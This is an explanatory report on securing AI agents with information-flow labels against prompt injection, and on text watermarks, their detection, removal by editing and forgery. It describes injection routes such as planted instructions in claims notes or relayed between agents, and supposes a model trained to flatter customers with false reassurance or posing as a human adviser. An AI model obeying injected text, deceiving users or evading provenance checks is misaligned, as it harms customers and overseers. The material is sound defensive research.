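It is hard to establish afterwards what shaped an answer, so security engineers often restrict what may shape it. Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, set out the classic rule in 1977, and it is one of the five definitions of integrity that Sandhu compared. *SPA* (2026) applies the rule to AI agents, where it means that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. The rule depends on who could have written the data, not on whether the data is true.

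In the simplest version, every piece of data has one of two labels, trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A result made from several inputs takes the lowest label among them:

$$\ell(\text{result}) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \ell(x_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n)$$

The symbol ⊔ combines labels, so that T ⊔ T = T and any label combined with U is U. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more detailed version in which each label lists everyone who might have written the data. If Ann or Bob could have written one document and Bob or Carol another, a summary of both is labeled {Ann, Bob, Carol}.

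Suppose the insurer's assistant can read two documents, the policy and a claims note. The policy is trusted because the insurer's lawyers wrote it. The claims note is untrusted because it contains text that the plumber, the customer or anyone else who reported the damage typed into a web form.

If the assistant reads only the policy, it can reply that the policy covers burst pipes unless the house stood empty for over thirty days. That reply is labeled trusted, but it doesn't tell the customer whether this claim qualifies. To answer that, the assistant also has to read the note, so its reply is labeled untrusted (T ⊔ U = U).

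The reply gets the same label even if the note contains only the plumber's phone number and has no effect on the wording. Costa and colleagues apply labels this conservatively because nobody can track precisely how each input affects a model's output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as a problem of granularity, since the model processes a single stream of tokens that may come from many sources.

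The low label then spreads to later answers. If the insurer files the reply and the assistant reads that file next week, its next answer is untrusted too. Nearly every useful answer about a claim depends on facts that someone outside the company supplied, so under the strict rule nearly all of them are untrusted, and the label gives the reader almost no information.

The customer's own question is hard to label because the right label depends on whose interests the system protects, and a provider, a deployer and a user may disagree about that. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted because they want to protect the user against outsiders. But an insurer could hardly treat a customer's message as authority to pay that customer's claim.

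### Keeping the labels outside the model

The main reason to accept these restrictions is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in its input data as an instruction from someone entitled to give one. For example, a claims note could contain a sentence addressed to the assistant instead of a description of the damage. Developers can train models to resist such text, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. Several designs therefore have ordinary software manage the labels and check them before each action, regardless of what the model has concluded.

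CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two models. The planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts values from the untrusted documents, and the program stores them in variables. For the insurer, the program might fetch the note, have the second model extract the date of the leak, look up the policy that applied on that date, and send the customer a summary. An instruction hidden in the note could make the extracted date wrong but could not add a step to the program.

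According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software that runs the program checks these records against rules and allows or refuses the call. This comes close to database lineage, because a conventional program moves the values and can track them.

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, is more flexible. Its planning model can read trusted results directly, and the software replaces a result with a variable name only if reading it would lower the conversation's label. When the planner needs information from a hidden text, it can query a second, isolated model and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, which is too little to contain a hidden instruction, so a rule may let the planner act on it. But one bit can still have a large effect. In an insurance claim, for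 example, the answer to "Was the house occupied?" may decide the whole payout.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and workplace chat tasks. Against an ordinary agent without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against any of the designs, but the agents completed fewer tasks, even when not under attack.

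| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, one label for everything it has read | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The second row shows how much the strict rule reduced task completion. Travel tasks avoided this drop because the rules allowed many travel tools to run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaked. FIDES recovered part of the loss elsewhere but did worse on travel, partly because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

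Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns developers that one untrusted item makes the rest of a run untrusted unless they remove it. The first release treats data from unlabeled sources as trusted, so a developer who forgets to label a source weakens the protection without anyone noticing.

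### Newer tests

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The remaining attacks all succeeded when one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as trusted. The same could happen if the insurer's assistant pasted a claims note into a request to a payments agent. An extension that keeps instructions separate from data in messages between agents cut the success rate to zero.

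On a separate set of 112 multi-step tasks, CaMeL still reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planner has to commit to a program before it sees any data. For example, a program written to handle one leak cannot add a second lookup if the claims note turns out to describe two.

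ELBA, the system that produced the bibliographies, lets the agent read first and plan afterwards. It follows the low-watermark variant of Biba's rule, which lets the agent read untrusted data but then restricts what it may do next. *Language-Based Agent Control* compares ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 workplace chat tasks, using four recent models. With rules enforced, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 tasks and ELBA completed 8 to 10. Without them, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 and ELBA completed 14 to 18.

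All four models resisted every standard AgentDojo attack even without the rules, so that test no longer shows what the rules add. Another test therefore simulated the worst case by forcing any agent that read a planted instruction to obey it. Up to 42% of the attacks then succeeded without the rules, and none with them. The rules also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%. Whether the protection is worth that loss depends on how likely the worst case is and how much damage a single successful attack could do.

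A blocked action does not have to end the task, because the software can ask a person to approve it. But people tire of these requests. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of them. Flowsh applies labels to agents that work on a computer's command line, and stores the labels with the files so that they last between sessions. It asks for approval only when the labels cannot show that an action is safe. The comparison system was a permissive sandbox (a restricted area for running programs) that asked about every action it could not guarantee was safe. Flowsh made 5.8 times fewer requests per completed task than the sandbox on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a coding benchmark. It also completed fewer tasks, by 7.9 percentage points on office work and 9.7 on the coding benchmark. No attack succeeded against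 Flowsh in tests without human approval.

Other researchers are trying to make the labels more precise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes graded labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. Costa and colleagues point to a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages that appear to matter and generates the answer again from those alone. This doesn't rely on an estimate of influence, because a message the model never received cannot have shaped the new answer. If the insurer's assistant produces an equally good reply without the claims note, the insurer can truthfully label that reply as trusted.

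All these systems mainly protect actions, such as sending a payment or changing a file. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential and let them through without a check, although each reply keeps its label. But for the customer with the burst pipe, the reply matters most. A false statement in the claims note could lead the assistant to tell the customer that the damage is covered, and FIDES would deliver that answer. The insurer's website could at least display the label, with a warning that the answer relies on information the insurer has not checked.

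### Goals that carry no label

Labels mostly serve one alignment goal, faithfulness to instructions. They can guarantee that a stranger's text did not determine an agent's actions, without anyone having to judge whether the text was malicious. They provide little evidence of whether the agent understood its legitimate instructions. Costa and colleagues note that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted.

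The guarantee also assumes that the model is trustworthy. Costa et al. and Kim et al. both list the model among the trusted parts of the system, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a follow-up to FIDES, makes the same assumption. The software labels what enters the model during a task, so it doesn't label a goal that the model acquired in training, which is already in the weights.

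Suppose the provider trained its model by rewarding conversations that left the customer satisfied, and the model learned to reassure people regardless of the facts. The insurer gives it only the policy and a legitimate instruction to answer accurately. The assistant tells the customer that the damage is covered. This reply is labelled trusted because every input was trusted, but the tendency that shaped it came from the model's training. The labels would not reveal the secret loyalties that Banerjee and Aarne describe either.

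The remedy Biba's rule suggests is to label the weights according to the data that produced them. Developers train most large models partly on public web pages that anyone could have written, so the weights and every output would be labeled untrusted. That label would be defensible, but it would not distinguish a model with a hidden goal from one without.

Some of the rules still constrain a model with a bad goal. A confidentiality rule that lets only authorised readers receive customer records blocks a leak whether an attacker or the model's training caused the attempt. But a system may instead allow data to leave if either the recipients are authorised or the decision rests only on trusted inputs. Costa and colleagues reason that when data goes to unauthorised recipients under the second condition, the disclosure can be assumed to be intentional, because no outsider influenced it. That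 assumption can fail if the model has acquired a goal of its own, because the user may never have intended the disclosure.

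## How does a watermark show that text came from a model?

The labels in FIDES and similar systems exist only inside those systems. When the customer with the burst pipe copies the assistant's reply into a file, the labels aren't copied with it. A watermark puts evidence of origin into the wording, as a statistical pattern that someone with the right key can detect. It is meant to show that a particular company's model generated the text, and it doesn't trace what caused the answer.

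### Why a label on the file is not enough

There is a more direct method for pictures and documents. Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), give a file a signed note that records where the file came from. The note is stored alongside the content, in the file's metadata. Camera makers and photo editors use the standard, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude attaches such a note to the image files it produces. The signature protects the note just as it protects the insurer's letter.

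The note is easy to lose. Saving a picture in another format or taking a screenshot can strip it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Copying text always removes it, because a paragraph pasted into an email has nowhere to hold metadata. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with EU law, therefore accepts a watermark alone on plain text. It calls for both signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio, video and text in document files.

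A provider could instead keep every output in a database and look up any text in question. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending a year at OpenAI, raised two objections to this in his 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. The first is privacy, because the search has to match fragments to catch edited copies, and a clever user could submit fragments to learn what other people had been asking for. The second is that a match proves little when the text is predictable. For example, a list of the first hundred prime numbers is the same whether it came from a model or a textbook. The Code allows logging as a supplement to a watermark but not as a substitute.

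Another approach is to train a classifier, a program that tells machine writing from human writing by its style. A classifier doesn't need the provider's help, so it can also catch text from models without a watermark. But *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) points out that classifiers may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than other writers. The differences in style that classifiers rely on may also shrink as models improve.

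### A key in place of chance

Aaronson proposed replacing the random draw of each token with a calculation whose results look random to anyone without a secret key. He gave the full rule in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023).

The software feeds the key, the last few tokens and a candidate token into a pseudorandom function, which returns a number *r* between 0 and 1. (Aaronson used groups of five tokens, including the candidate.) It does this for every candidate and picks the one with the largest value of

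$$r^{1/p}$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that candidate. With invented figures, the choice after "Damage from a burst pipe is" might look like this:

| Candidate | *p* | *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| covered | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| usually | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| not | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

The software picks "usually", although the model gave "covered" a higher probability. Different preceding words would give different values of *r*. If *r* for "covered" had been 0.90, its result would have been 0.86 and the software would have picked it. An unlikely token needs an *r* very close to 1 to be picked, and "not" would have needed about 0.99 here.

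Over many contexts, each token is still chosen exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. The token with the largest *r*^(1/*p*) also has the smallest −ln(*r*)/*p*. If *r* is uniformly random, −ln(*r*) behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens once a minute on average, and dividing by *p* gives the waiting time for an event that happens *p* times a minute. When several such events could happen first, each one does so with a probability proportional to its rate. The rates are the model's probabilities, which add up to 1, so each token comes first with probability exactly *p*. *TextSeal* (2026) gives the formal proof. A reader without the key therefore can't distinguish any single choice from ordinary sampling.

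Under this rule, the key and the preceding words determine every choice, so the same prompt would produce the same reply each time, apart from rounding differences between machines. Aaronson suggested that a provider could mix marked choices with truly random ones, which restores some variety but weakens the mark.

The number of tokens that *r* depends on is also a compromise. If *r* depended on the candidate alone, the software would favour the same words everywhere, and users might notice. If it depended on 500 tokens, a detector couldn't recognise a short excerpt.

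### What the detector adds up

To test a text, the detector needs the key but not the prompt, the model or its probabilities. It recomputes *r* for each token that actually appears and adds up

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln\frac{1}{1-r_t}$$

A token with *r* = 0.95, such as "usually" in the example, contributes 3.0. A token with *r* = 0.5 contributes 0.69.

In unwatermarked text, the words are unrelated to the key, so the values of *r* are uniformly random. Each term in the score then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, as *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) explains. For 200 tokens, the score averages 200, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.

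Watermarked text scores higher because the rule favours tokens with a high *r*, but how much higher depends on how much choice the model had. If two tokens are equally likely, the software picks the one with the larger *r*, and the average term rises from 1 to 1.5. If the model is certain of the next token, the software picks it whatever its *r*, and the average stays at 1. Entropy measures this amount of choice. For one token it is

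$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

in units called nats. Aaronson's central result is a lower bound on how far the average score of watermarked text exceeds *n*, the average for unmarked text:

$$\text{average excess} \;\ge\; c\,(H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_n), \qquad c = \frac{\pi^2}{6} - 1 \approx 0.645$$

Here *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on are the average entropies at each successive token. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) notes that Aaronson gave no proof of the bound in his talk, and provides one. *TextSeal* and the paper on speculative sampling state the same bound.

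For a passage of 200 tokens, the bound gives:

| Mean entropy per token | Comparable choice between two tokens | Guaranteed average excess over 200 | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 80% against 20% | 64 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 nats | about 99% against 1% | 6 | 0.5 |

Suppose the detector's owner accepts one false alarm per hundred unmarked passages. The detector would then flag scores above about 234. Watermarked passages of the first kind average at least 264, so the detector should catch most of them. For the second kind, the guaranteed average is only 206, well inside the range of ordinary human text. These lower bounds are slightly pessimistic. If every token really were a choice between two options with the probabilities in the table, the average excess would be about 75 for the first kind and 10 for the second, but the detector would still miss most passages of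 the second kind.

More text helps, though slowly. The number of tokens that a detector needs grows as

$$n \propto \frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where δ is the average entropy per token and α is the error rate that the owner will accept. Reducing the error rate is cheap because it enters only through a logarithm. Low entropy is expensive. If entropy falls to a tenth, the detector needs a hundred times as much text, so 20,000 predictable tokens give the same separation as 200 tokens at 0.5 nats.

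The watermark in the reply about the burst pipe would be hard to detect on both counts. A sentence of 20 tokens with 0.5 nats of entropy per token has an average excess of at least about 6, against a standard deviation of 4.5. If the assistant repeats phrases from the policy, both the entropy and the excess will be lower.

### A knockout tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues describe, also uses a secret key and the preceding words but picks the token differently. It hashes the key with the last four tokens to produce a seed. Each of a series of functions, *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, then uses the seed to assign a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. These values are effectively random, but anyone with the key can reproduce them.

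In a version with three rounds, the software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token such as "covered" may be drawn several times. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one in each pair with the higher value under *g*₁, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the four winners and compares them in the same way under *g*₂, and compares the last two under *g*₃. The final winner becomes the next token.

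A short calculation shows what one round does. Let *q* be the total probability of all the tokens that received a 1. A token with probability *p* and value *g* then wins with probability

$$p' = p\,(1 + g - q)$$

Suppose only "usually", at 20%, received a 1. Its chance rises to 0.2 × 1.8 = 36%, while the chance of "covered" falls from 70% to 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. The coin flips would come out differently after other words. Each token gets a 1 half the time, so the factor multiplying its probability averages exactly 1, and over many contexts every token keeps its original probability. Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds in most experiments. Running these rounds literally would take 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, so calculating the tokens' chances of winning directly is far quicker.

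The detector averages the values of *g* over all tokens and all rounds. The average should be 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for watermarked text. If the model is certain of the next token, all the candidates are identical and the tournament changes nothing, so this design has the same weakness as Aaronson's. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain, and that training on human feedback can have the same effect. Progress in AI may therefore weaken the watermark in each sentence.

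In tests on small open models, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's method in passages of the same length, mainly when entropy was low. It slowed one model by 0.57%. The detector can leave a passage unclassified when its score falls in an uncertain range, which lowers the error rate on the rest.

Before adopting the watermark, Google sent a random share of Gemini chatbot queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, both slightly in favour of the watermark but neither statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

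The live test is good evidence that the watermark doesn't annoy users, but it didn't measure how reliably a detector finds the mark in Gemini's replies. Ratings of single answers also wouldn't reveal that answers to the same prompt become less varied, an effect the researchers found elsewhere.

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the outputs "in a machine-readable format" and make them "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2, according to the European Commission's questions and answers about the Code. That extension, which has now expired, is in Article 111(4), according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), which includes the amendments that legislators passed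 in July.

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but providers that sign it can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while other providers have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. According to a list from the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed at least one of the code's two sections by November 18. The section for providers had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

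The Code requires signatories to watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, although it notes that the watermark may be less reliable than in very long texts. The calculation above supports this caveat, since 200 tokens are enough for a fairly confident verdict at 0.5 nats per token but far too few at 0.05. A threshold based on length alone ignores this difference between, for example, a short story and a table of tax rates.

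The Code also requires signatories to provide a detector, free of charge in most cases. Detectors for marks on pictures should be open to the public if the public may see the pictures. For plain text, companies may restrict access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, on the grounds that the results may mislead other people. This restriction is supposed to end once better detectors exist. Anyone with access can download the result as a signed record that includes a hash of the submitted text and the time of the test. The signature prevents anyone from changing the verdict later without detection, but the verdict is still a statistical estimate.

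### Which replies carry a mark

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, long before the law required it. Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for Claude. It covers every model launched since August 2, and Anthropic has been adding older ones. In early December, Anthropic listed 19 models with text watermarks, going back to Claude Opus 3. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or two similar settings, which control how freely the model chooses among tokens.

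Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to Europe. The mark also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. According to Anthropic, neither the mark nor the key contains information about the user, their organisation or the conversation.

Anyone can use a free tool to check a file for Claude's Content Credentials, but the text detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some companies that need to check their own outputs. The insurer might qualify, though the customer with the burst pipe would not.

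OpenAI has taken a narrower approach. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on October 5, 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and opens detection to researchers first. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the company's system, textGrain, marks eligible ChatGPT and Codex text for users in the EU, and that developers anywhere can switch it on for their own products. If the insurer is British and built its assistant on an OpenAI model, the replies would carry a mark only if the insurer had switched textGrain on, whereas replies from a current Claude model would carry one without the insurer asking.

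OpenAI has also released test figures, which Rijo (2026) summarises in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of unedited 200-token passages, the length at which the Code's duty begins. It caught far fewer once someone had edited them.

### What a detected mark proves

As with tests of model identity, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how much of the tested text came from the model. Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 passages, of which 50 came from ChatGPT. By OpenAI's figures, the detector would flag 40 of those 50 and about ten of the other 950, so one flag in five would be wrong. If half the passages had come from ChatGPT, about one flag in eighty would be wrong. Anthropic writes that someone with the key can assign a probability that Claude generated a text, but doing so requires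 an estimate of how common Claude's text is among the passages tested, which neither the text nor the key provides.

According to Anthropic, even a correctly detected watermark can establish only that Claude was "likely involved with the content at some point". It can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

A watermark depends on who chose the words. If a press officer writes a statement in German and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though the ideas are the press officer's. If Claude corrects only the commas, almost all the words remain the press officer's, and the few corrections may be too little to detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned communications teams that tidying up or translating human drafts could give them an AI signature. The warning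 is right about translation, but Anthropic's explanation makes a signature less likely after light proofreading. For edits between these two cases, the outcome depends on how much Claude rewrites.

No single detector can certify that a person wrote a text. If a detector finds no watermark, the text may be too short, someone may have paraphrased it, or it may come from a model that the watermark didn't yet cover. It may also come from another company's model, since each provider has its own key. Dathathri and colleagues add that watermarks are hard to enforce on open models, because anyone can download the weights and run them with their own sampling software.

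Provenance in the security sense covers history as well as origin. By that standard, a signed credential on a file does considerably better than a watermark in text:

| What a reader wants to know | Content Credentials on a file | Watermark in text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose system was involved? | The signer | The company whose key fits, with some probability |
| When? | A timestamp, where the system has the time | Not recorded |
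| What did the system do? | The record can list the operations | Not recorded |
| What happened afterwards? | An unrecorded change breaks the signature | Not recorded |
| Who can check? | Anyone with suitable software | Those whom the provider admits |

The left column describes what the format allows, but providers don't always use all of it. The Code requires a signed record of AI involvement, and a timestamp where possible, but only encourages details such as the system's name and the type of edit. The credential on a file from Claude indicates that Claude made or processed it, but not which of the two.

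A watermark also survives changes that a signature would expose. If the customer deletes "not" from a reply of 200 tokens, the deletion affects only that token's score and those of the next four under SynthID-Text's scheme. The detector would probably still find Claude's mark in a text that now means the opposite of what Claude generated. This tolerance makes a watermark useful on text that people copy and trim, but it also means that detecting the mark doesn't show that any particular sentence is unchanged.

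The mark also differs from a signature in that only its maker can check it. The detector uses the same secret key as the software that inserts the mark, as with a message authentication code. If a provider published the key, anyone could keep editing marked text until the detector no longer found the mark, or put the mark on text that the model never generated. Aaronson hoped for a scheme with a private key to insert the mark and a public key to check it, but said in 2023 that he did not know how to build one.

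A text watermark therefore provides weak evidence of a text's origin and no record of its history. Weak evidence can still be useful. For example, a newspaper that receives 300 near-identical letters to the editor, each long enough to test, would learn something important if most carried the same company's mark. For one saved reply about a burst pipe, the mark would add little to what the customer already knows.

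### Openness about AI involvement

Aaronson proposed the watermark as a contribution to AI safety. He argued that most harmful uses of a language model depend on hiding the model's involvement. A student who hands in a generated essay needs the teacher to believe that a person wrote it, and a government that floods blogs with generated comments needs readers to believe that people wrote them. A mark that reveals the model's involvement would make such uses harder without anyone having to define or detect each kind of misuse.

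The argument is sound for harms that depend on concealment, provided that the person who might be deceived can find out that the text came from a model. At present most readers can't. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* points out that a machine-readable mark is different from a visible label, and that the duty to display a label falls largely on whoever publishes the text. The AI Act requires a visible disclosure on text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. In most cases, regulators and researchers can find out from the watermark first, and readers find out only if a regulator or researcher tells them.

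The insurer's customer knew from the start that the reply came from a machine, so concealment played no part in the harm. The reply was wrong about the policy, and the watermark doesn't affect accuracy, so false replies carry the mark as well as true ones. Anthropic describes the choices that carry the mark as low-stakes, such as "overcast" or "grey", and says that the watermark has nothing to act on where only one word is right. That holds if the model gives the right word nearly all the probability. But the sampling software uses only the probabilities, so it treats a choice between "covered" and "not" the same way as a choice between synonyms. If the model gives "not" a 4% chance, watermarked sampling will produce "not" in about 4% of such contexts, as an ordinary random draw would.

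The watermark also doesn't show what the text is for, so a generated phishing email and a charity's translated leaflet can get the same score. The sampling software adds the watermark regardless of who the text says wrote it. If the insurer had instructed the assistant to pose as a human adviser, its account of twenty years spent handling claims would carry the watermark too. A regulator with access to the detector could discover that the account was generated, while the customer could go on believing that the adviser was human.

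## Can a watermark survive editing and still resist forgery?

If the customer changes "not covered" to "now covered" in the saved reply, a digital signature will expose the edit and a watermark will probably survive it, just as when the customer deleted "not". No single check can both certify exact wording and survive light editing, because it would have to reject the edited reply to do the first and accept it to do the second.

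A watermark that tolerates edits is easier to forge. Forging a watermark means putting a company's mark on text that its model never generated, perhaps to blame the company for it. Whether a watermark can survive editing and still resist forgery depends on how far a text can differ from the model's output before it counts as forged.

### Close and far

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, make that boundary explicit. They start from a rule Φ that returns 1 if two texts are close and 0 if they are far apart. The rule they work out in detail counts substitutions:

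$$\Phi(s,y)=1 \iff |s|=|y| \ \text{ and } \ s \text{ and } y \text{ differ in at most } \delta|y| \text{ positions}$$

If δ is 5%, someone can replace 20 words of a 400-word reply and the result is still close to the original. (The scheme counts bits, but words make easier examples.)

Let *Y* be all the outputs that an attacker has obtained from the watermarked model, and let *s* be the text that the attacker submits to the detector. The main guarantees are then:

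- Robustness: if *s* is close to some output in *Y*, the detector accepts it.
- Soundness: the detector rejects text that somebody produced independently of the keys, and so without having seen any watermarked output.
- Unforgeability: if *s* is far from every output in *Y*, the detector rejects it, even though the attacker has read those outputs and tried other texts on the detector.
- Recoverability: if *s* is close to an output, the detector also returns the stretch of original text that *s* came from.

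Each guarantee allows a negligible chance of failure. Earlier designers mostly proved both robustness and soundness, but they assumed a weaker attacker for soundness. An attacker trying to remove a mark may read watermarked text and query the detector, while one trying to trigger a false alarm may do neither. This assumption is reasonable for distinguishing a model's text from the writing of people who have never used it. The resulting soundness guarantee is too weak for assigning blame, because anyone who wants to frame the insurer can first read as many of its assistant's replies as they like.

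Robustness and unforgeability together amount to one condition:

$$\text{the detector accepts } s \iff \Phi(s,y)=1 \ \text{ for some } y \in Y$$

Under this definition, the reply with "now" in it isn't a forgery, because it is one word away from a real output. Lin and colleagues therefore settle part of the conflict by definition. If δ were zero, only exact copies would count as close, and the condition would become the usual one for a digital signature. Any larger δ allows some edits, so the condition no longer guarantees an exact copy.

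### A signature that tolerates edits

Some earlier schemes cut the text into blocks, signed each block with an ordinary digital signature, and hid the signature in the word choices of the next block, a technique called steganography. Nobody could forge a signed block, but changing one bit of it made the signature check fail.

The new scheme replaces the ordinary signature with a robust one. Its main ingredient is a property-preserving hash. Two ordinary hashes can't show whether two texts are similar. With a property-preserving hash *h*, software can work out from *h*(*s*) and *h*(*y*) alone whether *s* and *y* are close. The provider hashes a block *y* this way and signs the hash:

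$$\sigma = \big(h(y),\ \tau\big), \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Sign}\big(h(y)\big)$$

To check a block *s* against σ, the detector verifies the ordinary signature τ on *h*(*y*) and then compares *h*(*s*) with *h*(*y*). To pass, a forger must either produce a new valid τ, which would break the ordinary signature scheme, or reuse an old σ with a distant text that the hash comparison wrongly classifies as close, which would break the hash. Neither is feasible if the signature scheme and the hash are both secure.

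The model hides the signature of the first block in the second, the signature of the second in the third, and so on. The detector extracts the hidden signature from each block of a submitted text and checks it against the block before. Because it tries every starting position, it can find a copied passage in the middle of somebody else's letter.

The same hash can reveal the original. Suppose the original is 101100, the detector receives 101000, and strings count as close if they differ in at most two bits. The detector has the hash of the original, so it can test whether any string is close to the original. It flips bits of the received string one after another, starting from the left, until the result is no longer close. Here 001000 is still close and 011000 is not, so 001000 must be exactly two bits away from the original. The detector then flips each bit of 001000 separately. The string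 stays close only if the flipped bit was wrong, which is true of the first and fourth bits. Flipping both gives 101100, the original. Lin and colleagues prove that this works for every hash that preserves this kind of closeness. Their concrete scheme uses an error-correcting code, which does the same job with standard hash functions.

If the customer changed "not" to "now" in a long enough reply, a detector with recoverability would accept the edited text and also return the original. This restores some of the exactness lost by making the watermark robust. The watermark still can't certify the wording in front of the reader, but the reader can compare it with the original.

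### What the scheme needs

The scheme exists only as a set of proofs, and they cover only substitutions, which limits their use for real text. If the customer deletes "not" instead of replacing it, every later bit in that block shifts, and the block no longer counts as close. Later blocks would still verify, since the detector tries every starting position. Lin and colleagues believe signatures that tolerate insertions and deletions are feasible.

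The last block of any verified stretch is also a weak point. It carries the signature of the block before it, but no later block carries its own signature. Acceptance therefore guarantees closeness only for the earlier blocks.

A larger obstacle is predictable text. If the model gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 1, the software can make it match the hidden bit every time. If the model gives it a 90% chance, the software can match it only 60% of the time without distorting the model's choices. At 100%, the bits match half the time, by luck. The codes that repair these mismatches tolerate errors in fewer than a quarter of the bits, and the customer's edits count toward that limit.

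Ordinary prose falls far short of this. If the software writes each token as 17 bits, enough for a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, fairly varied prose at 0.5 nats per token has only about 0.04 bits of entropy per bit of text. Keeping mismatches below a quarter takes at least 0.5. (The entropy condition printed in the paper's theorem for secret-key detectors asks for more than two bits per bit, which no text can have, so its constants presumably need correcting.)

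Signatures are also too long to hide in a short text, such as a one-sentence answer about a burst pipe. An Ed25519 signature is 512 bits long. At 0.5 nats (about 0.72 bits) per token, hiding it would take more than 700 tokens per block, before adding the hash or any error correction, and the detector needs two blocks. Signatures in NIST's post-quantum standard, ML-DSA, are at least 2,420 bytes long, which would take about 27,000 tokens per block at the same rate.

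A second version of the scheme lets anyone check the mark with a public key. This version needs much less entropy, but the start of each block must stay unchanged, and the share of edits it tolerates shrinks towards zero as the blocks grow. Its proof treats the hash function as a perfect source of random values, a common idealisation in cryptography. The secret-key version instead relies on large systems of linear equations being hard to solve when some of the given answers are wrong.

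Predictable text does not make forgery easier, because the unforgeability proof doesn't depend on how well the signature is hidden. When the detector can't extract a signature, it misses a genuine mark rather than accepting a false one, which is the better error for a tool that people might use to assign blame.

### A record of everything the model generated

We can judge whether a detector is right only if we have defined the correct answer. In *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, Song and Shahabi (2025) define that answer before designing the watermark. They imagine a ledger that permanently records every prompt a model received and every response it gave. A selection rule determines which stretches of the responses count as the provider's. The ideal attribution function *R* returns 1 for text close to a selected stretch and 0 for all other text.

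A watermark is faithful if its detector almost always agrees with *R*, even on texts that somebody has designed to make them disagree:

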